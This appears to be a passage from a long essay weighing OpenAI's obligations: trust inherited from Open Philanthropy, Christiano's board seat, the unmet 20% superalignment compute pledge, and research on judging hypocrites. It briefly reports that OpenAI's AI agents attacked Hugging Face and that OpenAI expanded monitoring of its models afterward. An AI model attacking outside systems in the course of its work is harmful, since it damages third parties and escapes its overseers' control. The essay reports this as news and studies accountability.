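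In July 2024, soon after the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team resigned, *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (Raemon, 2024) called on 80,000 Hours to stop listing any jobs at OpenAI. Raemon accused the company of being manipulative and reckless, and thought the case for dropping Anthropic was less clear. The head of the job board replied that he too had lost confidence in OpenAI's commitment to safety. By then the board listed only information security and direct safety jobs at the company. He denied that a listing was an endorsement, because a job can be useful even at an organization whose mission one opposes. Critics answered that people who trust 80,000 Hours will see a listing as a recommendation, whatever its staff intend.

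The defense works for safety jobs, because somebody who distrusts OpenAI may have good reason to want careful people inside it. It works less well for an engineering job listed under "AI Safety," because an applicant could reasonably rely on that heading as a description of the work. Adding a sentence of warning beside each vacancy would have taken very little effort.

People can also rely more heavily on a job listing than on a grant. Someone who moves to San Francisco and turns down other work because of a listing loses something definite if the job isn't what it appeared to be. If staff helped OpenAI more than money did, career advisers may have helped it more than Open Philanthropy did.

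Some people who trusted OpenAI too much did not get that trust from a funder or a career adviser. *Losing faith in big tech altruism* is a post by someone who had expected OpenAI to build AGI and share the proceeds out of pure altruism, and it suggests that Altman's safety-focused messages may have created that expectation. Such trust rests on what OpenAI said about itself, so OpenAI can't disown it as somebody else's opinion.

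### Who has to answer for inherited trust

People who appeal to inherited trust may mean that OpenAI owes more because it accepted the endorsement. They may instead mean that those who vouched for OpenAI should scrutinize it more closely, or that anyone who relied on their word should correct an inflated view of OpenAI. OpenAI's defenders answer all three claims by saying that a third party's endorsement is not a promise by OpenAI.

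**OpenAI owes more because it accepted the endorsement.** The reply weakens this argument most. Suppose a tenant's former landlord writes him an enthusiastic reference. The tenant hasn't promised to be as tidy as the letter claims. Hawley's account ties distrust to a commitment, so on that account a new landlord can be disappointed in him but can't accuse him of breaking his word. The new landlord would have a stronger complaint if the tenant had read the letter first, known that part of it was false and let it go out anyway.

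OpenAI's staff reviewed Open Philanthropy's explanation of the grant before publication, including the passage about shared values, and there is no sign that they thought it false in 2017. By accepting the grant on these terms, OpenAI took on some duties toward its backer. It had to let Karnofsky do the oversight work it had agreed to, deal honestly with him, and avoid using his name to support decisions he opposed. It is still disputed whether someone at OpenAI changed his vote against the 2019 structure to an abstention. If so, the company broke the last of these duties and hid a warning from everyone who trusted his judgment, and it would deserve blame for that. But OpenAI doesn't have to fulfill every hope that Open Philanthropy's readers formed.

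**Those who vouched for OpenAI should scrutinize it more closely.** Their duty comes from what they said, so it applies even though OpenAI made no promise. Open Philanthropy told the public that OpenAI's leaders shared its values, so it should also tell the public if it changes its mind. It anticipated this problem in 2017, when it explained that it avoids paying for most of a grantee's budget partly because people may then see it as "more responsible for its actions than we want to be." It was comfortable funding OpenAI because OpenAI had plenty of other money. Having other donors does reduce a funder's control, but the funder is still responsible for its own recommendation.

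Karnofsky's marriage makes this duty awkward to carry out. People can suspect the funder of helping Anthropic if it criticizes OpenAI, or of protecting an old decision if it keeps quiet. A reviewer with no ties to either company would avoid both problems. Anyone who recommended Anthropic to donors or job seekers has the same duty to examine Anthropic closely, while a journalist who never vouched for OpenAI has no such reason to single it out.

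Those who relied on the endorsement should correct their inflated view of the developer, but only by as much as the endorsement inflated it. Suppose a woman thinks a developer is equally likely to handle AGI responsibly or not. She then learns that an expert funder has endorsed it, which she considers four times as likely if the developer is responsible than if it isn't. Her odds go from 1:1 to 4:1, or from 50 to 80 percent. If she later decides that the endorsement was worthless as evidence because the funder relied on the developer's own staff, she should return to 50 percent, and go lower only if she has evidence about the developer's own conduct.

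She now has the same confidence in both developers, 50 percent. From the outside this can look unfair, because her confidence in the endorsed developer fell by 30 percentage points while her confidence in the competitor that nobody endorsed didn't change. Some of the safety community's disillusionment with OpenAI may be a correction of this kind, which would be justified even if OpenAI had broken no promises. Such a correction is a reason to stop giving OpenAI extra credit, but not to give it less credit than a company with the same record.

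### Christiano on the board

On September 9, 2026, Christiano joined the OpenAI Foundation's board and its Safety and Security Committee, which put another respected safety researcher in a position similar to Karnofsky's. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was also joining the company's board, but the OpenAI Foundation says he is only a non-voting observer on that board. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will now stay out of all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations, so the government loses his help with testing AI models.

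Christiano tried not to lend OpenAI his reputation, so he described joining the board as neither an endorsement nor a criticism. He was also frank about the danger, putting the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4 percent in the next year and 15 percent in the next three. But many more people will see his name on the board than will read his disclaimer.

The OpenAI Foundation also used Christiano's reputation when it announced his appointment, calling him "an independent voice" on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate and saying that people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions make its governance stronger. OpenAI Report Card suspects a publicity move because of the timing, about seven weeks after news broke of the attack on Hugging Face. Whatever the motive, OpenAI's side can't dismiss this claim as a third party's endorsement, because this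 time the Foundation itself said that Christiano's presence made its oversight better, whereas in 2017 it was a funder who told the public that OpenAI could be trusted. The Foundation therefore has a duty to the public to make its claim true, for example by giving him full information and letting his committee use its power to stop a release.

Some safety researchers think Christiano will now be less useful as a critic. In the discussion of *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, one of them wrote that ties to OpenAI had led researchers, including Christiano and the commenter, to behave with low integrity. The commenter took the appointment as a commitment not to speak frankly about AI companies. Another participant thought it reasonable for some people to give up their public voice to talk sense to powerful institutions, as long as others stay independent.

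Christiano confirmed in the same discussion that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which restricted criticism of the company, and had never addressed it publicly. He said he had no OpenAI equity when he joined the government and has none now. A participant who had treated his silence as a warning sign found his explanation fairly reasonable. The silence is still some evidence about how he might behave as a director, but it is weak evidence because he mostly wasn't responsible for overseeing OpenAI during those five years.

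Karnofsky's case gives a better reason for caution, because a director's objections may have no effect on public trust if nobody outside the board hears about them. The Foundation could address this by publishing how each committee member votes on whether to stop a release, with technical and commercial secrets removed. Until it does, people who trust OpenAI more because Christiano is on the board won't know whether he is winning the arguments there.

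## The pledge of 20 percent of computing power

The compute pledge is the most measurable of the four grounds for holding OpenAI to a higher standard. OpenAI promised a fifth of its compute to the control of superintelligence, with a starting date and a deadline, so its own records should show whether it kept its word. The other three grounds are harder to measure because the charitable mission has no number attached, the stop-and-assist clause depends on a judgment about who is close to AGI, and the trust that came with Open Philanthropy's grant depended on what other people believed. The pledge would be easier to test if OpenAI had stated it more clearly and published how much compute it used.

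### What OpenAI promised in July 2023

OpenAI stated the promise twice in its announcement. In the opening paragraph, it said it was starting a new team and "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort." Later, it said this compute would go "over the next four years to solving the problem of superintelligence alignment." It called the Superalignment team its "chief basic research bet" but added that it expected "many teams to contribute."

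The 20 percent of compute was a pledge, unlike the four-year target for solving the problem. OpenAI warned that it might miss the target but gave no such warning about the compute.

"Secured to date" most naturally refers to a fixed amount, the compute OpenAI had secured by July 5, 2023. Many people took the pledge to mean a fifth of all OpenAI's compute, including whatever it added later. Even the fixed amount is uncertain, because a company can secure chips by contract long before they arrive.

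It is also unclear how much computing time on the chips OpenAI was offering. If it meant a fifth of its July 2023 chips for four years, alignment researchers would get the same amount of computing every year. If it meant a fifth of one year's computing, spread over four years, they would get a quarter as much each year. According to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), nobody told the team which it meant. One of Kahn's sources said the promise could have meant "20% each year for four years," 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent for three years and the bulk in the fourth.

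"This effort" seems to mean the new team, but the later sentence allows for including other teams. OpenAI was clearer about the research topic. It described the team's research as additional to its existing work on making models like ChatGPT safer and on problems such as misuse and bias. For example, a filter that stops ChatGPT from insulting its users is safety work, but it wouldn't count toward solving superintelligence alignment.

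### How small a fifth can become

These differences matter because OpenAI's computing capacity has grown so fast. Measured by electricity use, it rose from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* treats the first two figures as year-end totals. After allowing for newer chips doing more calculation with the same electricity, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew around fourfold a year.

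Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing capacity in the first year of the pledge, and that this capacity quadrupled every year. It would then have 400 units in the second year, 1,600 in the third and 6,400 in the fourth. The table shows the share of each year's capacity that alignment would receive under different readings of the pledge.

| Reading of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
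|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 units a year | 5% | 1.25% | 0.31% | 0.08% | 20 |
| 1 unit a year for three years, then 17 | 1% | 0.25% | 0.06% | 0.27% | 20 |
| 20 units a year | 20% | 5% | 1.25% | 0.31% | 80 |
| A fifth of all compute | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 1,700 |

The most demanding reading requires 85 times as much compute as the least demanding. The exact growth rate makes little difference to this pattern. If capacity only tripled each year, like OpenAI's electricity use, five units would still be less than 0.2 percent of total capacity by the fourth year.

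A careful reader could work this out from the announcement. When one participant in a discussion forum cited the pledge as a sign that Open Philanthropy's grant had paid off, another replied that a fifth of OpenAI's 2023 compute would be a tiny fraction of what it had in 2027. But Leike, who was to lead the team with Sutskever, made the pledge sound more generous. On the day of the launch he wrote that "20% of compute is not a small amount," according to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating 'Superintelligent' AI* (2023).

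Leike was right about the first year, at least if OpenAI meant to set aside a fifth of its chips. Farrow and Marantz's New Yorker profile of Altman, which Mowshowitz quotes, describes the promised compute as potentially worth more than a billion dollars. That number of chips became a small commitment only because OpenAI acquired so many more.

### What the Superalignment team received

OpenAI sets its compute budgets every quarter, and researchers can request more chips between budgets. About half a dozen people familiar with the Superalignment team told Kahn that the team's regular budget was far less than promised and that executives routinely refused its requests for more. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, helped make the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

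The team still did some research. In December 2023 it published experiments in which a weaker AI model controlled a stronger one. But one source said the shortage of compute held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

Some of the complaints came from named former employees. When Leike resigned in May 2024, he wrote that his team had been "sailing against the wind" for months and had sometimes been "struggling for compute." William Saunders told a Senate committee that September that the team's leaders and many key researchers had resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful." Saunders (2024) added that the whole industry had incentives to put rapid development first.

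Kahn's sources disagreed about when the trouble started. Five said it got worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023. Sutskever had voted for the removal and never returned to work, and the team had nobody else with enough influence to win arguments over chips. Another source said the problems went back to the beginning. If so, OpenAI can't blame the boardroom fight for them. The fight would be a poor excuse anyway, because it didn't reduce the number of chips OpenAI had or the danger of superintelligence.

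In Farrow and Marantz's account, published in April 2026, four people who worked on or closely with the team put its actual resources at 1 to 2 percent of the company's compute. A researcher on the team said most of this was "on the oldest cluster with the worst chips." The researchers believed OpenAI was keeping better hardware for work that made money, which OpenAI disputes.

The 1 to 2 percent may be a share of a much larger total than the one OpenAI used for its pledge, so OpenAI may have delivered more than a tenth of what it promised. If OpenAI had 100 units a year in July 2023 and was quadrupling its capacity annually, it would have had about 317 by May 2024, when it dissolved the team. One to two percent of that is between 3 and 6 units a year, which is close to a promise of five units a year but far below a promise of 20. If the four people were measuring against the July 2023 total,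 the team was getting only 1 or 2 units a year. Against a promise of 20, that would be at most a tenth, as with the imaginary developer that pledges 20 units of safety work and does 2.

The complaint about old chips is also weaker than it seems, because OpenAI had promised a share of the compute it had already secured, and much of that was bound to look old a year later. Still, giving the team mostly the worst of that compute would not fairly meet the 20 percent pledge.

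These accounts have limits as evidence. The four people in the New Yorker may overlap with Kahn's half a dozen, so the two groups together shouldn't count as ten independent witnesses. Kahn's sources also stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in OpenAI. But the accounts agree on the main point, that the team received nothing close to a fifth of the July 2023 compute, and they fit what Leike and Saunders said publicly.

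The most damaging detail is Murati's reported reply to Leike's complaint. According to Farrow and Marantz, she told him to stop pressing the point because the commitment had never been realistic. They paraphrase her, so her exact words might have been more careful. Still, she would have had little reason to call five units a year unrealistic, since OpenAI could easily spare that as it grew. Her reply makes more sense if she thought OpenAI had promised a full fifth of its chips, at least in the first year, when ChatGPT needed them too. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, has since said it could have grown faster with more compute, so giving chips to alignment research would have slowed its growth. But OpenAI made its promise seven months after releasing ChatGPT, when it already knew that its products would compete with research for chips.

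### OpenAI's answer to the senators

On July 22, 2024, five members of the US Senate (2024), including Brian Schatz of Hawaii, asked Altman whether OpenAI would honor its commitment to spend 20 percent of its computing power on AI safety research. They also asked what steps it was taking to do so or, if it would not, what the real percentage was. Their question left out the words "secured to date," which gave OpenAI a good opportunity to explain what it had meant.

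Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied on July 31 that the company still upheld the commitment. He wrote that it was "always intended to apply to safety efforts happening across our company" and not only to one team, which was a considerable change from the promise a year earlier. He did not give the percentage. Altman repeated the claim the next day in a post reproduced in NDTV's *OpenAI says dedicated to safety in letter to US lawmakers*.

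| Statement | Amount | Purpose | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announcement, July 2023 | 20% of compute secured to date | Superintelligence alignment | Four years |
| Kwon's letter, July 2024 | At least 20% of the compute OpenAI "had secured" | AI safety | "Multi-year" |
| Altman's post, August 2024 | At least 20% of "the computing resources" | Safety across the company | Not stated |

Kwon was careful to write "had secured," which fixes the amount at its 2023 level, but few readers would notice. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ‘Dedicated’ to Safety in Letter to US Lawmakers* (2024) reported a promise to allocate 20 percent of OpenAI's computing resources to safety research over multiple years. Readers could easily misunderstand Altman's wording in the same way. Read literally, his statement commits OpenAI to much more compute than the original announcement did, though for a much wider range of work.

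One OpenAI critic at first called Kwon's answer "straightforward gaslighting," because everyone the critic knew of, including people at OpenAI, had thought the compute was for the Superalignment team. The critic later reread the announcement and accepted that OpenAI had promised the compute for work on a problem, not to a particular team. That correction is fair, so the team's low share doesn't by itself prove that OpenAI broke its promise.

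But the correction doesn't fully support Kwon's defense of OpenAI. The critic still thought that work on the safety of current products didn't count, and that OpenAI had violated the spirit of the pledge by giving the team neither the compute nor a plan for when it would come. The announcement supports the first point, since in it OpenAI separated superintelligence alignment from its other safety work. Kwon was right that several teams could share the compute, but wrong to suggest that any kind of safety research would count.

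It is also unclear which other teams could have used the computing power in the first year, since Leike said at the launch that most of OpenAI's existing alignment team had joined the new one. OpenAI can reasonably say that others contributed, but it would have to show that they did a great deal of work on superintelligence alignment to make up for the computing power the new team didn't get.

### The search for a newer figure

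OpenAI's defense has become stronger since 2024 because the company now seems to do much more alignment research. In April 2026 an OpenAI researcher who posts as roon, and who said he was on the alignment team, wrote that it was "one of the largest and most compute rich research programs" at the company. In his view, OpenAI usually dissolves particular teams because of the people involved, and the work continues elsewhere. He compared the current research, such as looking for deception and supervising models' written reasoning, with the Superalignment team's work.

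Roon has an interest in defending his employer and team, and he didn't give a percentage. A research program could be among the largest at OpenAI and still use a small part of its compute, most of which might go to training new models and running ChatGPT. His statement also isn't evidence of what happened in 2023. But if he is right, OpenAI may well have used more compute on alignment by now than the fixed pledge required. In the illustration, just 1 percent of capacity in the third and fourth years would come to 16 plus 64 units, or 80, which is as much as a pledge of 20 units a year would have required over all four years.

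Mowshowitz doubts that this research will help much with superintelligence. He thinks most of it improves the behavior of present and near-future models, in the hope that the methods will work on stronger ones. But he has the same doubt about the original team's research, so his objection is a better argument against OpenAI's research strategy than against its claim to have continued the work.

In August 2026, OpenAI published another 20 percent figure, which is easy to confuse with the pledge. After its AI agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI expanded the automated systems that watch its models for dangerous behavior. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimated that this monitoring used roughly 20 percent of the inference compute it covered. (Inference means running a model, during or after training, to produce answers or actions.) Roon joked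 that this was "superalignment achieved," according to a later post by Mowshowitz.

Heath (2026) points out in *Will Anthropic slow down?* that the figure is a fifth of the internal inference OpenAI monitors, not of all its internal inference. The amounts could still be large compared with the 2023 promise. If OpenAI monitored inference worth a tenth of its capacity in the fourth year of the illustration, or 640 units, the monitoring would take 128 units.

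It is debatable whether monitoring counts toward the pledge. The 2023 announcement listed using AI to supervise other AI among the team's research topics, and OpenAI expected teams to help with "scaling them up to deployment," so counting monitoring isn't obviously dishonest. But OpenAI promised to solve alignment, and in August 2026 it listed monitoring and alignment as separate safeguards. Monitoring is useful for catching a model that misbehaves, but it doesn't correct the model's tendency to misbehave.

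Altman also told Heath in August that OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and monitoring, but he didn't say how much. In February, OpenAI wrote that companies like itself were in a unique position to do alignment research needing "significant compute," but it didn't say what share of its own compute went to that research. OpenAI does not appear to have published how much of the 2023 pledge it has delivered.

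### The letter and the spirit

Whether OpenAI has literally broken its promise depends mostly on the schedule. The most natural reading of "dedicate" is that OpenAI would set aside a fifth of its chips from the beginning. It almost certainly didn't do this, so on that reading it broke the promise in the first year. But OpenAI never wrote that the compute would arrive in equal amounts over the four years, which don't end until July 2027. If delivering it late in that period is enough, OpenAI has not yet broken the promise and may already have kept it.

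OpenAI could certainly still fulfill the pledge. Under the least demanding reading, it owes 20 units in total. At the illustration's fourth-year capacity, it could produce 20 units in about 27 hours by using all its chips for alignment, and 80 units in about four and a half days. Nobody at OpenAI can plausibly say in 2026 that the fixed amount is unrealistic.

Delivering the computing power late is more reasonable than it sounds, because it fits OpenAI's original research plan. The Superalignment team hoped to build an AI system that could do alignment research about as well as a person, then use "vast amounts of compute" to run it on the larger problem. The plan therefore needed more compute at the end than at the beginning.

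However, OpenAI doesn't seem to have acted as if it were following this schedule. Its executives could have told the researchers that their chips would come in 2026 and helped them plan. Instead, they reportedly refused the team's requests and left it guessing about the schedule, and Murati reportedly called the whole commitment unrealistic. OpenAI then dissolved the team after ten months and reassigned the remaining staff. Even on a schedule that saved most of the compute for the end, the refusals are harder to defend because researchers need some compute early on to find out which ideas deserve vast amounts later.

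In its first year, OpenAI broke the spirit of the promise. The promise still mattered, because nobody solved the problem of controlling superintelligence in 2023 or 2024. After Leike resigned, Altman and Brockman explained the change of direction by writing that "empirical understanding can help inform the way forward," and they proposed to concentrate on rigorous testing of models under development. This may have been a sensible judgment about research, but it would justify spending the promised compute on different alignment experiments, not withholding it.

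OpenAI may have repaired some of the damage since then. If its alignment program is now among its best supplied with computing power, OpenAI deserves credit, even if the change came too late for the people who left. Critics who still write as though OpenAI had abandoned alignment are wrong about what it does now. But OpenAI can't expect outsiders to give it full credit based on one employee's ranking.

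OpenAI could settle much of the argument over the pledge by publishing how much compute it had secured by July 5, 2023, how much it has used on superintelligence alignment each year since, and which projects it counted. These totals would reveal little to competitors about its present plans, and OpenAI already publishes its overall capacity. In the 2023 announcement, OpenAI said that solving the problem of superintelligence alignment would include convincing the machine learning and safety community that it had been solved. It made no such promise about the compute, but it would be odd to ask for less evidence of compute use than of a solution to one of the hardest problems in science.

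### "A pretty effective retention tool"

Leike, who led the team and so was in a good position to know why its members stayed, told Farrow and Marantz that the pledge "was a pretty effective retention tool." The case for blaming OpenAI more than a competitor that promised nothing is strongest when particular people relied on OpenAI's promise. A researcher who stays because of promised compute gives up other jobs, while the company keeps a skilled employee whom a competitor might have hired.

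OpenAI also used the pledge to recruit. In the announcement, it mentioned the 20 percent just before saying that it wanted excellent researchers and engineers to join. It told successful machine learning researchers who had never worked on alignment that "this is your time to make the switch." Someone who changed fields in response took a bigger risk than someone who only changed employers, because they would have to build a reputation in a new subject with whatever compute OpenAI gave them.

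The pledge also gained OpenAI goodwill among outsiders. *OpenAI launches Superalignment taskforce*, a commentary on the announcement, called it "a real and meaningful commitment of serious firepower," though its author was deeply skeptical of the research plan.

Leike's phrase proves less than critics want it to. He didn't name anyone who would otherwise have left, or say what they lost by staying. A completely sincere promise would also have kept staff, though "tool" may suggest that OpenAI made the promise for that purpose. A good salary is also a retention tool, and there is nothing wrong with offering one as long as the company pays it.

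What executives believed while people were staying matters more. If they already thought in July 2023 that the commitment was unrealistic, they got work from people by encouraging an expectation they did not intend to meet. Scanlon's principle about misleading inducements forbids this even without a promise. If they came to this view later, they did not deceive anyone at the start, but they should have told the team immediately. Murati's reported remark that the commitment was "never realistic" doesn't settle when they came to this view, because she may have been speaking in hindsight.

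Leike and Sutskever relied on the promise but also helped make it, since the announcement appeared under their names. Leike's staff could reasonably ask why he hadn't obtained a definite schedule before advertising the figure to recruits. But he did press for the compute, and when he didn't get enough, he resigned and said so in public. He has since moved to Anthropic, which gives him a reason to criticize OpenAI, though he complained publicly about compute before the move.

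OpenAI might answer that its researchers were experts who knew the company and could have left once they saw their budgets. This is partly true for the staff, who could see within a few months that the chips weren't coming and so had less time to rely on the promise. But leaving and explaining why could cost them money. Kahn reported that OpenAI's exit agreements at the time let the company take back former employees' vested shares if they criticized it. Altman said he hadn't known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. Kwon told the senators that the company would no longer enforce agreements not to criticize it unless the promise was mutual.

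While those agreements were in force, outsiders were much less able than employees to find out what was happening. They first learned the details of the refused requests in May 2024, after OpenAI had enjoyed ten months of goodwill.

Mowshowitz describes a similar experience. Someone offered to fund a company he might start, and because of the offer he gave up other opportunities and damaged an important friendship. The backer then called the original terms unrealistic and offered much worse ones. Mowshowitz admits he should have seen this coming, but he still thinks the backer treated him badly. The researchers who stayed at OpenAI can say the same. They may have been too trusting, but OpenAI benefited from their mistake and was the only party that could have corrected it, by telling them how many chips they would get.

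## Why people blame those who claim good motives more harshly

Most people who are angry with OpenAI never worked there, gave it money or turned down another job because of its promises. Unlike the Superalignment researchers, they can't say they lost much by trusting it. Their anger may still be a response to a real wrong. But psychologists have found that people are hard on anyone who claims good motives and falls short, sometimes harder than on someone who never tried. Some of the anger may therefore come from this tendency, and OpenAI might have faced it even if it had behaved fairly well.

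### Hypocrites and false signals

In *Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?*, Jordan, Sommers and colleagues (2017) argued that people dislike hypocrites for giving a false impression of how they behave, and not simply because their words and actions conflict. The Association for Psychological Science's *We Dislike Hypocrites Because They Deceive Us* describes the five studies that tested this. In one, 619 people read about possible wrongdoing, such as a student cheating on a take-home chemistry exam. Participants thought better of a character who condemned the wrongdoing, but only when they didn't know how that character had behaved, because they were treating the condemnation as evidence of good conduct. In another study, condemning a wrong improved a character's reputation more than saying "I don't do that."

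The best evidence for the theory comes from "honest hypocrites," who condemn something but admit that they sometimes do it. Participants judged them no worse than people who did the same thing and kept quiet. This suggests that inconsistency alone does not explain the dislike of hypocrites, since honest hypocrites also act against what they say. Participants did not forgive hypocrites who instead admitted to a different, equally serious wrong.

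Jillian Jordan, the lead researcher, concluded that false signals explain the "entirety" of people's dislike of hypocrites. That is a broad conclusion to draw from short stories about exams and missed deadlines. Jordan and Sommers (2022) were more cautious in *When does moral engagement risk triggering a hypocrite penalty?*, writing that hypocrites "can—but do not always" seem more immoral than ordinary wrongdoers.

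OpenAI's best-known claims were about itself, so it is more like someone who falsely says "I don't do that" than someone who condemns others. Jordan and her colleagues tested this case too, with 451 participants. In one story, Becky and a friend discuss someone who downloads music illegally. Becky condemns it, says that she doesn't do it, or says nothing, and soon afterwards she does it herself. On a scale where higher was better, participants gave hypocrites an average of 32, liars 36 and silent wrongdoers 45. In a smaller replication with 338 people, the averages were 35, 36 and 47. The replication did not confirm that people rate hypocrites lower than liars, but participants again rated both much lower than silent wrongdoers. The gap between liars and silent wrongdoers matters more for OpenAI, because its critics compare it with developers that made no such claims.

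These results support blaming OpenAI more when a claim won it trust it didn't deserve. But Becky contradicts herself almost immediately, while a company can make a sincere claim and change its mind years later. OpenAI's founders probably meant what they said in 2015 about not needing a financial return, and the company announced its capped-profit arm publicly in 2019. The compute pledge fits the theory better, because it earned OpenAI praise and helped it keep researchers while executives were reportedly refusing the team's requests for chips. Resenting this isn't a bias, because people gave OpenAI credit for something it wasn't doing and it let them go on believing it.

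### Tainted altruism

The experiments in *Tainted Altruism* (Newman and Cain, 2014) are more worrying for OpenAI's critics. In them, people sometimes rated an act that mixed charity with self-interest lower than a purely selfish one. In the first experiment, 162 adults judged a man who volunteered for several hours a week at a woman's workplace to win her affection. They rated his morality at 4.75 out of 9 if she worked at a homeless shelter, but 5.62 if she worked at a coffee shop.

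According to Newman and Cain, the man at the shelter looks bad because people compare him with someone who volunteers out of kindness, whereas they don't compare the man at the coffee shop with anyone better. Newman told Yale Daily News that when people hear of someone doing good at a profit, they wonder, "why can't they be all-the-way good."

If this is right, reminding people of the alternative should change their ratings. Newman and Cain told 145 adults about a store owner who wanted more customers. In one version he gave millions to charity for the publicity, and in the other he spent the same amount on advertising. Some participants who read about the donation were also told that he could have bought advertising instead, which would have left charity with nothing. Some who read about the advertising were told that he could have given the money to charity. Alcala, Johnson and colleagues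 repeated the experiment in *The tainted altruism effect* (2022) with 501 people chosen to resemble the US population, after publicly registering their plans.

| Average rating out of 9 | Newman and Cain | Alcala and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Donation, no reminder | 5.70 | 5.28 |
| Advertising, no reminder | 6.34 | 6.76 |
| Donation, with reminder | 6.53 | 6.56 |
| Advertising, with reminder | 5.49 | 5.58 |

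The reminder reversed the order in both the original study and the replication. Without a reminder, the original result was borderline significant, but the replication found a much larger gap. According to FORRT's *Good deeds gone bad*, an entry in a catalogue of replications, Harrell and Traeger confirmed a related finding in 2026, that people see someone who helps for selfish reasons as less altruistic than someone who doesn't help at all.

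This habit can harm the cause people care about. Newman and Cain asked 93 adults to choose between a fundraiser who took a percentage and one who charged a small flat fee but often raised less. Participants who imagined running a charity gave up about $173,000 on average to avoid the fundraiser who took a percentage, compared with $59,000 for those who imagined running a corporation.

Critics of OpenAI could easily make the same mistake. They may compare it with an ideal charity that builds AGI safely and never needs investors, but make no such comparison for Meta, because nobody expected Meta to be a charity. The reminder for them would be that OpenAI's founders could have started an ordinary company in 2015, with no mission for the attorneys general to enforce.

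However, the effect was milder when Newman and Cain asked 206 adults about a real company. The clothing company Gap had pledged half its profits on certain products to fighting HIV/AIDS and malaria. People who read only about the donation rated Gap's morality at 7.12. Those who also read that Gap kept the other half rated it at 5.93, about the same as the 5.86 from people who heard nothing about the campaign, though they liked Gap somewhat less than that group did. Mentioning the profit mostly removed the moral credit Gap got for its donation, and didn't make Gap seem less moral than it did to people who hadn't heard of the campaign. If people judge OpenAI in the same way, this habit better explains why they give it little credit for its charitable side than why they would consider it worse than Meta.

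### Whether the harshness is only a bias

*Social Rewards Protection Theory* (Hafenbrädl, 2026) connects research on hypocrisy with research on tainted altruism. On this theory, people reserve praise, trust and status for good deeds that require a sacrifice. Someone who claims these rewards without making the sacrifice seems to be cheating, and people punish cheats. If the theory is right, the penalty should disappear when someone admits to a selfish motive.

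Hafenbrädl tested this in six experiments with 4,732 adults. In a new version of the shelter story, the man told the woman at his interview that he was only there because he wanted to date her. Participants then rated him almost the same at the shelter (5.07) and the coffee shop (5.09).

Another story, which 1,195 people read in different versions, is closer to OpenAI's situation. The owner of a small drug company wants loans to develop a drug. She expects to make $7 million and also plans to give the drug away to poor people in developing countries. When she stressed the free drug to investors and left out the profit, participants rated her morality at 6.32. They rated her at 7.99 when she mentioned both, and rated an owner who had no charitable plan and discussed her profits openly at 7.45. When participants were reminded that the owner who left out the profit could have skipped the charitable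 plan, her rating rose to 7.19, closing most of the gap with the owner who had no such plan.

The effect also appeared when people had a little of their own money at stake. In a game, 1,522 people decided how much of 30 cents to entrust to a partner. On average, they sent 5.6 cents less after learning that the partner had boasted of donating to charity without mentioning a bonus for doing so. They sent only 2.6 cents less if the partner had admitted to the bonus.

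Hafenbrädl concludes that this harshness is not just a bias, because it reserves social rewards for people who are likely to do good when it requires a sacrifice. This is a good defense of people who marked down the secretive drug company owner, but a weaker one of those who marked down the store owner, since the story doesn't mention him claiming to be generous. They seem to have inferred from his donation that he wanted admiration. Alcala and colleagues found that people also rated him more deceptive when he donated (5.06) than when he advertised (3.36), though he had apparently told no lies.

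OpenAI asked people to trust it because of its mission, so its critics don't have to assume anything of this kind. But like the drug company owner who told investors everything, OpenAI has been open since 2019 about seeking profit for investors. Someone who joined in 2021 could not reasonably complain that OpenAI had hidden its commercial side, though they might still complain about particular assurances, such as its claim that the nonprofit's control was critical to safety.

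### Altman's answer on integrity

OpenAI's founders set themselves an unusually high standard. According to The New Yorker's *Sam Altman May Control Our Future*, the founding premise was that OpenAI would have to be different from other technology companies, and its chief executive had to be "a person of uncommon integrity."

For that profile, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz asked Altman whether running an AI company came with "an elevated requirement of integrity." In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, they write that until recently he had answered such questions with an unqualified yes. This time he added that there are "a lot of businesses that have potential huge impact" on society, for good or bad. He later sent a statement that began, "Yes, it demands a heightened level of integrity." They also report that the vast majority of people they spoke to thought Altman no longer asks to be judged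 by the standards he first proposed.

Altman's spoken answer is weak evidence that he had lowered the standard. He didn't deny that AI companies need unusual integrity, and people often think aloud in interviews. He returned to his old answer in his written statement, so he can't object if people hold him to it. But he was asked to compare AI with other industries, so by answering yes he didn't concede that OpenAI deserves harsher judgment than its competitors. The founders' claim to be different is a better reason to judge OpenAI more harshly.

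The research on honest hypocrites doesn't establish whether OpenAI would correct the false signal by openly lowering its claims. In Hafenbrädl's experiments, the characters who disclosed their motives did so before they got what they wanted. The drug company owner, for example, mentioned her profits before anyone lent her money. Hafenbrädl didn't test what happens when the disclosure comes after people have already given their trust.

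If a farm sells eggs as free-range while keeping the hens in cages, then changes the label to "eggs," it stops misleading buyers, but its earlier customers still paid too much. The farm owes them an explanation and perhaps some money. If the hens really were free-range until the label changed, the farm owes those customers nothing. Openly lowering a claim therefore stops a false signal but doesn't repair the harm it has already done. For OpenAI, the important question is whether each claim was true while people were relying on it.

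A company must also admit that it is lowering the claim. Kwon didn't do this in his letter to the senators, because he presented the broader compute pledge as the original one. Altman's admission that OpenAI was wrong to worry about releasing GPT-2 doesn't help much either, since it is like the hypocrite's confession to an unrelated wrong.

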